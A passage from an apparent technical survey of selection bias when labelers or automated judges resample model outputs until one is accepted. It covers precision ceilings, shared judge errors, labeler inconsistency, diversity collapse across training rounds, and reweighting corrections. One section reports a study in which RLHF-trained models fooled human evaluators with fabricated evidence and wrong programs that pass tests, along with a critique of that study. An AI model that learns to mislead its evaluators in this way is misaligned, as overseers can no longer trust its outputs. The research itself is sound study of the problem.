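To find the best number of attempts, the researchers gave each accepted program 1 point if it was correct and subtracted a penalty if it was wrong. A problem with no accepted program scored zero, and extra attempts carried no penalty. When the penalty was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero. At low penalties, some models benefited from many more attempts because their false positives increased only slowly. The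 researchers could not explain why the models differed in how quickly their false positives increased.

Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B treats 58% of problems as easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest as hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. These figures imply that programs accepted on the first, second and third draws are correct 84%, 58% and 42% of the time. Another draw is worth making only if the expected benefit of accepting a correct program exceeds the expected harm of accepting a wrong one. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is two draws. The limit falls to one if the harm is twice as large, and to zero if it is ten times as large.

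Unlike a labeler's patience, these limits don't depend on how much time or effort each draw takes. They do require that a problem can be left unsolved, which a labeling project doesn't allow if it needs an accepted response for every prompt.

### Stronger models and harder mistakes

Iyengar reanalyzed the released programs and found that the tests accept a larger share of wrong programs from stronger models. On HumanEval, that share ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues' result because they measured something different, the share of accepted programs that are wrong.

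Both can be true because a strong model makes fewer mistakes to begin with. Suppose the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. With these acceptance rates, 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's data would be cleaner overall, although each of its mistakes would be about twenty times as likely to pass as one of the weak model's.

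For judges that give scores, part of this effect comes from the choice of threshold. Iyengar compared two Llama 3.1 models using 19 reward models. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the reward models passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When Iyengar adjusted the threshold so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only 9 did. A test suite has no such threshold to adjust. With either kind of judge, a developer who measured the error rate on last year's model should measure it again on this year's.

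### When judges share their mistakes

One remedy is to have several labelers judge each answer and accept only those a majority approves. If three labelers made independent errors at the rates above, a majority would accept 97.2% of correct answers and 2.8% of wrong ones. Precision on the harder prompt would rise from 0.32 to 0.65.

The calculation fails if all the judges accept the same wrong answers. In the extreme case, each answer convinces either every judge or none, so a hundred judges are no better than one. When the judges' errors only partly overlap, voting amplifies whatever most judges believe. Iyengar proves that more votes lower the precision ceiling exactly when they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

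In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of fooling a judge, and the other 40% each have a 5% chance. A single judge accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a very large panel accepts 60%, because it approves every answer that fools most judges. If the judges all accept the same 90% of correct answers and the model is right 40% of the time, precision falls from 0.56 with one judge to 0.50 with the panel.

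Iyengar tested this with public data in which eight language models judged answers from Llama 3.1 70B. Each vote came from one of the eight, picked at random. The table compares one vote with nine votes on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Success means ending with a correct answer.

| Effect of nine votes instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
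|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | Up 5% | Down 25% |
| Acceptance of correct answers | Up 3% | Up 7% |
| Average precision ceiling | Unchanged at 0.72 | From 0.57 to 0.64 |
| Change in success, in percentage points | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.2 to +4.8 |

On MATH-500, the extra votes lowered the ceiling on 61% of problems but barely changed the average. At least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. On GPQA, the judges' mistakes differed enough for voting to help, and it helped more as the number of candidates grew. How much extra votes help therefore depends on the task, and a developer can find out only by checking whether some of the answers are correct. Human labelers with the same guidelines and training may also share blind spots, but these experiments do not show how often.

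### People as judges

The ceiling applies to people as well as to software, because its derivation assumes only that a verdict doesn't depend on how many responses came before. The reasoning about late acceptances also applies to people. The best limits on the number of attempts do not, because they reflect the error rates of particular test suites. The tests in those experiments accepted every correct program and always gave the same program the same verdict, and we shouldn't expect a labeler to do either.

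In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accept wrong answers. In one task, 35 evaluators with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to check a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for that answer. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote. Each task used 250 questions, and evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

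The evaluators judged models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For the passage task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model built for that task and another with one built from general chat preferences. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

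| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they were not putting in less effort. Their comments and verdicts suggest that the trained model's errors had become harder to catch. It invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs usually failed the first test.

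At these error rates, a model that was right 20% of the time would have a precision of at most 0.46 before training and 0.34 after it, even if the programmers accepted every correct program. The rates come from difficult tasks under time pressure, so they are probably too high for a short factual question. But labelers also resample most on difficult tasks.

Researchers dispute whether ordinary RLHF causes such a large increase. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll fixed these problems in the setting with the general reward model and also switched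 to a newer language model there. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating. They did not retest the other two settings, but they found that the programming task also cut off about a third of its prompts.

The critique weakens the claim that standard training teaches models to mislead. It does not change how often people in the study accepted wrong answers, and the critics did not repeat the human part of the study. For a labeler who resamples from a model that has not had RLHF, the figures from before RLHF are more relevant. The later figures show what could happen if a developer trains on whatever persuades a poorly informed judge. Several rounds of training on accepted responses would plausibly have the same effect, but Wen and colleagues did not test this.

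### Labelers who disagree with themselves

A labeler can also accept wrong answers by judging inconsistently. Suppose a labeler judges 90% of responses correctly and guesses at random on the rest, and so accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. On a prompt that the model gets right 5% of the time, half the accepted answers are wrong, because the labeler sees 19 wrong answers for every correct one.

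In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of inconsistency in two public datasets. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot responses, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the researchers found three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. One annotator scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

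Annotators with above-average inconsistency also rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits were poor predictors of inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily screen for it in advance. However, consistent annotators aren't necessarily accurate, and the study does not establish which verdicts were right.

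If inconsistent labelers are also more permissive when they judge responses, resampling would give them extra influence. A labeler who accepts twice as often as another needs half as many draws per session, so if both work the same hours and read at the same speed, the more permissive one would contribute twice as many accepted responses. Under a fixed set of comparisons, both would contribute equally.

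Data that includes wrongly accepted answers can still be useful. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) trained large models on flawed demonstrations written by smaller ones. The large models became more accurate than the small ones, though much less accurate than models trained on correct demonstrations. Adding DPO with equally unreliable comparisons then brought little or no improvement. DPO needed a strong KL penalty to keep the model from learning the judge's errors, but that penalty also kept the model from unlearning the errors in the demonstrations. DPO did help when the judge always picked the better answer.

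This suggests that an unreliable labeler may do less harm to fine-tuning on accepted responses than to preference training. The comparison is indirect because the demonstrations in this experiment were not produced by resampling. Ye and colleagues also cite earlier work that found flaws in ChatGPT training data that had been rated "flawless", which indicates that commercial labeling has the problem too.

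### Fatigue and repeated rejection

The ceiling depends on the labeler checking the twentieth response as carefully as the first. Labelers may become careless or lower their standards, and there is some evidence that labeling quality declines over time.

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labeled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students' agreement, measured with a version of kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last. Two of the students also gave the same label several times in a row more often as the work went on, which the researchers interpret as labeling without much thought.

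Fatigue is only one possible explanation for the decline in agreement. The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labeled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. The later batches were also the most spread out, partly because of coursework deadlines, so the effects of time gaps and tiredness are hard to separate. Labeling speed didn't explain the decline, since the students sped up most between the first and second batches, while agreement held steady. The decline also does not show that any of the students became more lenient.

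There is less evidence from preference labeling. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality declined by 0.08 per hour when annotators made either-or choices, compared with 0.03 when they could record hesitation. Each group had only five annotators, too few to support a general estimate.

Repeated rejection might also change a labeler's standards by changing what they expect of the model. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a study in which changing people's beliefs about what an AI agent could do changed which behavior they preferred. A labeler who has just read fifteen bad answers has also learned something about what the model can do. They might settle for less, or they might become more suspicious and inspect the next answer more closely. None of these three studies had people reject one response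 after another, so the idea that rejection itself lowers standards remains a conjecture.

If labelers become more lenient after repeated rejections, even a modest change would matter. Suppose that after ten rejections the labeler accepts 20% of wrong answers instead of 10%, and 95% of correct ones instead of 90%. On a prompt that the model answers correctly 5% of the time, precision would fall from 0.32 to 0.20 for all later draws, and about 22% of sessions would reach an eleventh draw. On a prompt that the model answers correctly 80% of the time, fewer than one session in half a million would get that far, so almost all of the extra errors would be on hard prompts.

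## What happens to variety across prompts, answers and training rounds

Hard prompts may end up with few or no examples, which can weaken a dataset even when the labeler never accepts a wrong answer. Critics of selection argue that unusual kinds of answers disappear in the same way, and that the loss grows each time developers train a new model on an older one's accepted responses. Defenders reply that most of the lost variety was bad answers.

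### Easy prompts crowd out hard ones

As the comparison of prompt weights showed, drawing the same number of outputs for every prompt favors easy prompts. Accept-until-good restores the balance by drawing more often on hard ones, but a limit on draws brings back part of the imbalance. The table gives expected values for a team with 100 easy prompts (acceptance rate 0.9) and 100 hard ones (acceptance rate 0.1).

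| Rule | Examples from easy prompts | Examples from hard prompts | Hard prompts with no example | Total draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten draws each, keep all that pass | 900 | 100 | 35 | 2,000 |
| Accept-until-good, no limit | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1,111 |
| Accept-until-good, limit of 5 | 100 | 41 | 59 | 521 |
| Accept-until-good, limit of 22 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 1,013 |

With a limit of five draws per prompt, labelers abandon 59% of the hard prompts, and easy prompts make up 71% of the data. A limit of 22 keeps 90% of the hard prompts but saves only 9% of the draws.

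In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a severe imbalance of this kind in MetaMathQA, a widely used set of synthetic solutions to mathematics problems. Its creators sampled solutions from GPT-3.5 and kept those with the right final answer. The problems came from the MATH training set, where people had graded them into five levels of difficulty. The hardest level had the most problems in the original set, but 51.1% of them had no solution in MetaMathQA, and the rest supplied only 10.5% of all solutions.

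To fix this, Tong and colleagues kept drawing until each problem had a set number of correct solutions, which extends accept-until-good to many accepted answers per prompt. For one dataset, they aimed for 40 correct solutions to every problem. For another, they made the number proportional to how often the model failed on the problem, up to 192, with at least one solution for the easiest problems. They compared both with a dataset built by sampling every problem the same number of times. All three datasets held about 590,000 examples each, and the same seven-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after fine-tuning.

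| Model | Equal draws per problem | Equal solutions per problem | More solutions for harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The two stronger models gained only about a point. Tong and colleagues suspect that these models had already learned most of what they could from the problems. Because the datasets were the same size, extra solutions to hard problems replaced solutions to easy ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, all four models scored 0.6 to 1.4 points lower with the dataset weighted toward difficulty than with equal draws.

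Annotators who resample until one output looks good keep one example per prompt, which may be enough for easy prompts but not for hard ones. When the difficulty-weighted dataset was small, making sure every easy problem had at least one solution raised accuracy on GSM8K by about 8 points. Making sure every hard problem had at least one solution, in a dataset otherwise built from equal draws, did little to raise accuracy on MATH.

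Equal coverage also takes many draws. Collecting all 40 solutions for more than 90% of problems required a limit of up to 2,048 draws per problem, or about 5 million draws in total. The difficulty-weighted dataset needed a limit of at least 8,000 per problem, and more than 15 million draws in total, to reach its own targets for 90% of problems. The researchers chose to go above 95%, which took about 150 million draws. Software can check that many responses against an answer key, but a labeler who reads one a minute would need 34 hours to read 2,048 responses to a single problem.

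In *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a schedule that uses less compute. In their example, the model attempts every problem twice, then makes ten more attempts at each unsolved problem and 100 more at each one still unsolved. By calculation, this favors moderately hard problems. Problems with an acceptance rate of 0.1 would get an average of 3.8 correct solutions, compared with 1.9 at a rate of 0.9 and 1.0 at a rate of 0.01, where 32% of problems would still have none.

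The reported gains are small and uneven. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these solutions alone, accuracy rose from 90.6% to 95.1% on problems about tables but fell from 50.0% to 42.5% on AMC23, a set of competition problems. On four of the other five benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most 1.1 points. They did not test a dataset built from the same number of attempts at each problem, so their results don't show whether the extra attempts on hard problems helped.

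### Prompts that drop out

In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied how often chatbots side with users who ask for personal advice. Before scoring a response, they used a language model to check whether the response engaged with the user's question at all, instead of, for instance, criticizing its grammar. If it didn't, they drew another response, and after five failures they discarded the prompt.

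The paper used this filter to evaluate models, not to build training data, but the filter can change the mix of prompts in the same way. Some of the methods compared only added an instruction to the prompt, and their responses often failed the check. With five draws per prompt, a method loses 3% of prompts if its acceptance rate is 0.5 and 33% if it is 0.2. Two methods can therefore be scored on different sets of prompts, and each score describes accepted responses, not the first reply a user would see. The paper plots each method's average number of draws and number of discarded prompts, so readers can check how much selection took place.

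A strict enough standard can eliminate every prompt. To create training pairs, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a model simulate the people affected by a conflict, each of whom could veto a response. A pair needed one response that nobody vetoed. This worked for Qwen3-8B, but with Llama 3.1 8B the simulated people vetoed every response, so the researchers had no training data until they changed the settings.

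### Variety among answers to one prompt

In theory, a single round of selection by a consistent judge removes no acceptable kind of answer, because discarding the responses that fail doesn't change the relative odds of those that pass. Actual training doesn't fit this theory as neatly, and two 2026 studies have conflicting results.

In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on its own solutions to GSM8K problems for five rounds. The model's accuracy before training was 80.5%. In each round the model wrote eight solutions per problem, and Zhang used a rule to select which ones to keep. The strictest rule required a correct answer and used software to check for arithmetic errors and inconsistent values. Zhang measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores how much the wording of different solutions to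 the same problem overlaps, so a higher score means less variety.

| Solutions kept | Share kept in round 1 | Overlap after round 1 | Overlap after round 5 | Accuracy after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per problem, at random | 12.5% | 0.32 | 0.64 | 73.2% |
| Those with the most common answer | 80% | 0.31 | 0.40 | 85.1% |
| Those with the correct answer | 78% | 0.31 | 0.41 | 85.8% |
| Those that also passed the step checks | 52% | 0.30 | 0.35 | 91.0% |

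Every model's solutions became more alike, most of all for the model trained without a quality filter and least for the one with the strictest filter. Zhang suggests that checking the steps keeps the model from settling on fragile shortcuts that happen to give the right answer. The comparison is confounded, however, because in the first round the unfiltered model trained on one solution per problem, while the model with the answer check trained on about six.

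Chance can explain some of the narrowing, even without a filter. Suppose a model learned to reproduce its N training responses to a prompt exactly. A rare kind of answer that happened to be missing from those N responses would never return. By a standard result from population genetics, the probability that two responses are of different kinds would be multiplied by 1 − 1/N each round, on average. With eight responses, about half the variety would be gone after five rounds, and with one response, all of it after the first. Real models generalize from one prompt to another, so they should lose variety more slowly.

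In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) found that variety can grow. They used pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model always solves half of the problems and never the rest, its pass@8 is 50%. If it instead solves every problem on 20% of attempts, its pass@8 is 83%, although each attempt is less likely to be correct.

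In one experiment, a verifier criticized an eight-billion-parameter model's solutions to hard math problems, and the model revised them for up to 20 rounds. In the strongest setup, with both the verifier and the model trained for this process, pass@k generally rose over the first ten rounds. For larger values of k, it eventually peaked, and the peak often came later on harder problems.

In each round, the model revised its answer to a single problem in response to criticism of its previous attempt, without being retrained. Wu and Raghunathan compared this with having the verifier pick from fresh samples, using the same amount of computation. Revision did better for two of the three versions of the model. The exception had been trained only to get its first attempt right and had never learned to use feedback. Wu and Raghunathan conclude that resampling only sharpens the distribution a model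 already has, whereas feedback can reshape it. Their conclusion about resampling is consistent with the truncation formula, which can only make existing responses more or less likely.

The two studies are compatible. A model whose solutions become more alike in wording can still solve more problems, and higher accuracy alone can raise pass@k.

### When repeated selection compounds

Suppose a developer trains a model on accepted responses, collects new accepted responses from it and trains again. If the judge makes no errors and keeps the same threshold, and the first round of training is perfect, every new response passes and the second round changes nothing. In practice, some failures survive the first round and later rounds remove more of them, but the process still converges to the truncated distribution.

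Selection by an error-prone judge keeps compounding. If the judge accepts response y with probability a(y), each round multiplies its share by a(y) and rescales the total to one. After t rounds, the share is proportional to

π(y) × a(y)^t.

Suppose half of a model's responses are step-by-step explanations, which labelers accept 80% of the time, and half are analogies, which they accept 40% of the time. After one training round, explanations outnumber analogies 2 to 1, and after five rounds, 32 to 1. By then, analogies have fallen from 50% of responses to 3%, while the overall acceptance rate has risen only from 60% to 79%. The shift is slower when the acceptance rates are closer together. If they are 80% and 76%, the ratio is only 1.3 to 1 after five rounds and 2.8 to 1 after twenty.

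Relative selection compounds even when the judge is perfect, because each response is compared with others from the same improved model. Each round of best-of-n raises the distribution function F to the power n, so t rounds are equivalent to one round of best-of-n^t. Five rounds of best-of-4 therefore select as strongly as taking the best of 1,024 responses from the original model. Similarly, if a labeler always accepts the top tenth of the current model's responses, only the top hundred-thousandth of the original distribution remains after five rounds. A labeler whose standards rise as the model improves would fall between this case and a fixed threshold.

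Preference training can drift in a similar way. In the study of advice, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rebuilt their preference pairs from the current model in every round. Among responses that took an explicit position on general advice questions, the share endorsing the user's actions fell from 83% after one round to 70% after two and 45% after three, compared with about 50% for human responses. The researchers suspect that further rounds would keep lowering the rate, because the simulated vetoes only approximate what a reasonable person would say. The number of rounds therefore helped determine how critical the model became.

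### Retraining on what users pick

Ferbach and colleagues prove what happens in the long run when each new model trains only on the outputs that users picked from the previous one. They use the same choice rule as for Midjourney, so a user who sees K outputs picks output x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is its reward. When K is very large, one round changes the distribution from p_t to

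p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r under p_t).

If one output has a reward one point higher than another, each round of retraining multiplies the odds in its favor by about 2.7. After t rounds, the distribution is proportional to p_0(x) × e^(t·r(x)), where p_0 is the original model and r is the reward. The optimum of the penalized reward objective is proportional to p_0(x) × e^(r(x)/β), where β is the size of the penalty, so the two distributions are identical when β = 1/t. Ten rounds of retraining match reinforcement learning with a penalty of 0.1, and twenty match a penalty of 0.05. Continuing to collect picks and retrain therefore has the same effect as lowering the penalty, whether or not the team intends it.

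The formula for an error-prone labeler has the same form. Since a(y)^t equals e^(t·log a(y)), t rounds of accept-until-good match the penalized objective with log a(y) as the reward and β = 1/t. This match does not require a large set of candidates. For a perfect labeler, log a(y) is zero for every response that passes and minus infinity for every other, so multiplying it by t does not change it.

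With few candidates, selection is gentler, because no output can become more than K times as likely in one round. Even so, for any K of at least 2, Ferbach and colleagues show that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × (variance of e^r) / (highest possible e^r).

The average reward stops rising only when all the model's outputs have the same reward. In the limit, the average reaches its maximum and the variance of the reward falls to zero. If the original model gave some probability to outputs with the highest possible reward, the final distribution is the original one truncated to those outputs, with their relative odds unchanged.

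Variety among equally good outputs therefore survives in theory, though the proof assumes perfect training on unlimited data. The collapse in the spread of rewards also requires reward to have a maximum. In the running example, quality follows a bell curve with no maximum, so if reward equals quality and K is very large, each round raises the mean by one point and leaves the spread unchanged.

One experiment tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using an image classifier to simulate the user's choices. In each of ten rounds, an image generator produced 50,000 images and then trained on the 2,500 selected by the simulated choices. When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes, which follows almost directly from the choice of reward.

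In the second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in the class it rated most likely, so it favored no class explicitly. The classes still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some kinds of image than others. Similarly, labelers who prefer responses they can check quickly might shift a model toward topics where checking is easy, even if they have no preference about topic.

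Which outputs get selected also depends on who is choosing. Ferbach and colleagues cite a warning in the documentation of Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a dataset of rated synthetic images, that its raters were mostly from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic backgrounds. Repeated selection would amplify that group's tastes.

### Adding reference data

Developers can limit the collapse by mixing fixed reference data into every round. This data can be human-made examples or ordinary, unselected samples from the original model. In the earlier example, labelers accept explanations 80% of the time and analogies 40% of the time. If the two are equally common in the reference data, we can calculate the mix at which the model settles after many rounds.

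| Reference data in each round | Explanations | Analogies | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 91% | 9% | 0.76 |
| 50% | 64% | 36% | 0.66 |
| 90% | 52% | 48% | 0.61 |

Even a little reference data prevents analogies from disappearing, but keeping them common means giving up most of the improvement in acceptance.

The confidence experiment on CIFAR-10 fits this pattern. When real photographs made up two thirds of the training data, the ten classes stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then leveled off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model can move. Let λ be the ratio of picked data to reference data. If λ is less than 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence from the reference distribution never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)). With four candidates (K = 4) and 10% picked data, the limit is 0.41. The proof doesn't cover cases where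 the share of picked data is 1/K or more, which is a quarter or more with four candidates.

The gains also depend on who selects the outputs. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) prove that when some selectors are careless or hostile, reward is sure to rise only if their choices correlate positively with genuine preferences. They also prove that adding real data is not enough to fix this.

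### When users' tastes follow the model

The theorem about users' picks assumes that their tastes never change. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), users' preferences shift after each round, moving a fixed fraction of the way toward the average features of the new model's output.

If training uses only picked data, the system can settle on any single output, with the model producing only that output and users preferring it. An output takes over if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and users' tastes. The starting conditions can therefore decide which of many end points the system reaches. The researchers prove that with enough reference data there is only one end point, and the system reaches it from any start.

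In 20-round simulations on CIFAR-10, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% when simulated users initially preferred airplanes. When users initially preferred cats, the model moved toward cats instead. With 90% reference data, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases.

We can learn little about drifting tastes from these runs, because preferences moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output in each round. After 20 rounds, users' original tastes still carried 82% of the weight. The collapse resembles the earlier one with a fixed preference for airplanes, and Wei and colleagues report that changing the speed of drift did not change the overall pattern. The proof does not explain the stability seen with reference data. At the experiment's setting for how sharply users choose, the proof requires picked data to be less than about one part in ten billion, but the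 experiment used one part in ten. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the constants in the proof reflect the worst case.

A final experiment suggests that the content of the reference data matters as well as the amount. The experiment aimed to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% or more of the output, although users initially preferred airplanes. When half of the training data was reference data spread evenly over the ten classes, all four fell short, at 5.9% to 7.7%. Raising the reference share to 80% brought all four above the target. A reference set designed for the purpose also brought them above it, with a share of only 33%. It cost about a third less than the 80% mix, under prices the researchers had assigned to make images of these four classes expensive.

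## Whether the bias can be corrected

Developers can mix ordinary samples into later training rounds only if they have some. A team that stored only the accepted responses and no longer runs the model that wrote them would have to reconstruct the rejected ones. How much it can recover depends on what else the software stored.

### Accepted responses alone

With a hard threshold and no other data, researchers cannot infer anything about the rejected responses from the accepted ones. Suppose the accepted responses have distribution t, and a model writes from t with probability w and from some distribution g over failing responses the rest of the time. The accepted responses have the same distribution for every g and every nonzero w, so researchers cannot tell from them whether the model always passes or passes once in a million tries.

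Even knowing the acceptance rate isn't enough to recover the model's mean quality from the accepted responses. In the running example, the acceptance rate w is 0.1 and accepted responses have a mean quality of 1.75. The other 90% could have any quality up to 1.28, so the model's overall mean could be anything up to 1.33.

An analyst can learn more by assuming a shape for the whole distribution, but the answer then depends on the assumption. If quality has an unknown minimum and its density falls exponentially above that point, the part of the distribution above the threshold has the same shape wherever the minimum is. Accepted responses that exceed the threshold by 0.47 on average would then fit an acceptance rate of 50% and an overall mean of 1.42, or a rate of 0.1% and a mean of −1.50.

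A bell curve does better in principle because its tail changes shape with distance from the center, but in practice the changes are small. A model with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1.22 passes the threshold about 3% of the time. Its accepted responses average 1.75, the same as in the running example, with a standard deviation of 0.43 instead of 0.41. Telling the two models apart would take thousands of accurate quality scores, and would work only if quality really followed a bell curve.

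### Weighting by the chance of acceptance

The bias can be corrected if every response has some chance of acceptance and the developer knows that chance. Accepted responses occur in proportion to π(y)a(y), where π(y) is the probability that the model produces response y and a(y) is the probability that the labeler accepts it. Weighting each accepted response by 1/a(y) cancels a(y) and restores the model's own distribution.

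Suppose 80% of a model's responses are plain and labelers accept 20% of them, while the other 20% are polished and labelers accept 80%. Accepted responses of each style then make up 16% of all draws, so the accepted set is half plain and half polished. Weighting each accepted response by the inverse of its style's acceptance rate, which is 1/0.2 = 5 for plain and 1/0.8 = 1.25 for polished, restores the original ratio of 80 to 20.

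The correction becomes unstable when some responses rarely pass. Suppose 1% of the model's responses are admissions of not knowing the answer, plain responses now make up 79%, and labelers accept only one in a thousand admissions. About 97% of datasets with 1,000 accepted responses will contain no admissions, so the weighted estimate of their share will be zero. Most of the other datasets will contain exactly one, whose weight of 1,000 will push the estimate to about 24%. The estimate is right on average over many datasets but badly wrong in nearly every one. Capping the weights at 50 would prevent the jump, but the estimate would then average about 0.05% instead of 1%.

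Weighting can't correct for outputs that have no chance of being accepted, because none of them appear in the data. Ovaisi and colleagues describe the same problem in search engines. Some methods weight each click by the inverse of the chance that a user saw the result, which assumes that every relevant result has some chance of being seen. If the engine shows only the top results, those below the cutoff have no chance, however relevant.

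Labeling software could avoid zero probabilities by occasionally storing a response the labeler rejected. If it did this for 5% of rejections, flagging the response and ending the session each time, passing responses in the running example would have a weight of 1 and failing ones a weight of 20. About 31% of the stored responses would be failures, which the developer could leave out of training and use only for measurement. An estimate of how common a feature is would be about as precise with 1,000 stored responses as with roughly 380 fresh ones.

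Without such a design, developers have to estimate the acceptance probabilities from features of the prompt or response, and the weights correct only for what those features explain. An experiment with an automatic check in place of a labeler suggests how much this correction can miss. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) examines whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. Pan and Pan edited one part of an arithmetic problem and checked whether the model's answer changed as it should. Because software could compute the right answer to every edited problem, they could measure this even when the model got the original problem wrong.

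Some researchers run faithfulness tests only on problems that the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan found that this restriction raised GLM-5.3's measured faithfulness by 7.4 percentage points on 1,000 problems. Measured faithfulness rose in all four model setups they tested. They measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations, and differences in difficulty accounted for 22% to 43% of the increase. Weighting by difficulty cannot remove bias that arises among equally difficult problems, so they recommend evaluating every response where possible.

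### Heckman's correction and the retry limit

Heckman's method can be used without knowing acceptance probabilities or the quality of rejected responses, but it does require the features of those responses. Mai and Wu (2023), in *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model*, set out its two steps. In labeling, the analyst first uses all draws to estimate how features such as length affect the chance of acceptance, and uses this estimate to calculate the inverse Mills ratio for each accepted response. The second step is to regress quality on the features and this ratio, using accepted responses only.

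The method also needs at least one variable that affects acceptance but not quality. Without one, the inverse Mills ratio depends on the same features as quality does, and only its curvature distinguishes the two effects. Mai and Wu note that the ratio is close to a straight line over a wide range. For example, as the threshold moves from 0 to 2 standard deviations above the mean, the ratio rises from 0.80 to 2.37 and stays within about 0.06 of a straight line. The regression then can't separate length's effect on quality from its effect on acceptance. Mai and Wu cite a simulation in which an ordinary regression on the biased sample beat Heckman-type corrections that lacked a valid variable of this kind.

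One candidate is a randomly assigned limit on retries. Suppose software allows three draws in half the sessions and thirty in the rest. Half the prompts are easy, with an acceptance rate of 0.5 per draw, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.01. Hard prompts then make up 3% of the accepted responses under the short limit and 21% under the long one. The limit changes which prompts enter the data without changing how well the model answers them. If the labeler's standard is steady, the limit also doesn't change which responses pass on a given prompt, so it meets Heckman's condition for studying the prompts that drop out.

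The limit is much less useful for studying selection among responses to the same prompt. A labeler who doesn't know the limit is equally likely to accept a given response under either limit. Labelers who do know it may lower their standards as they approach it, which would provide the variation the method needs. But they may also check less carefully or start to value different things, and the correction would then fail because it assumes only the threshold changes.

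A developer can test part of this. The software assigns the limits at random, so the first draws should be similar in both groups, and a difference in how often they are accepted would show that the limit affects labelers' standards. It would not show whether only the threshold had moved. To find that out, the developer would need someone unaware of the limit to rate the rejected responses as well, and would then have little need for Heckman's method.

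### Rewards from implicit feedback

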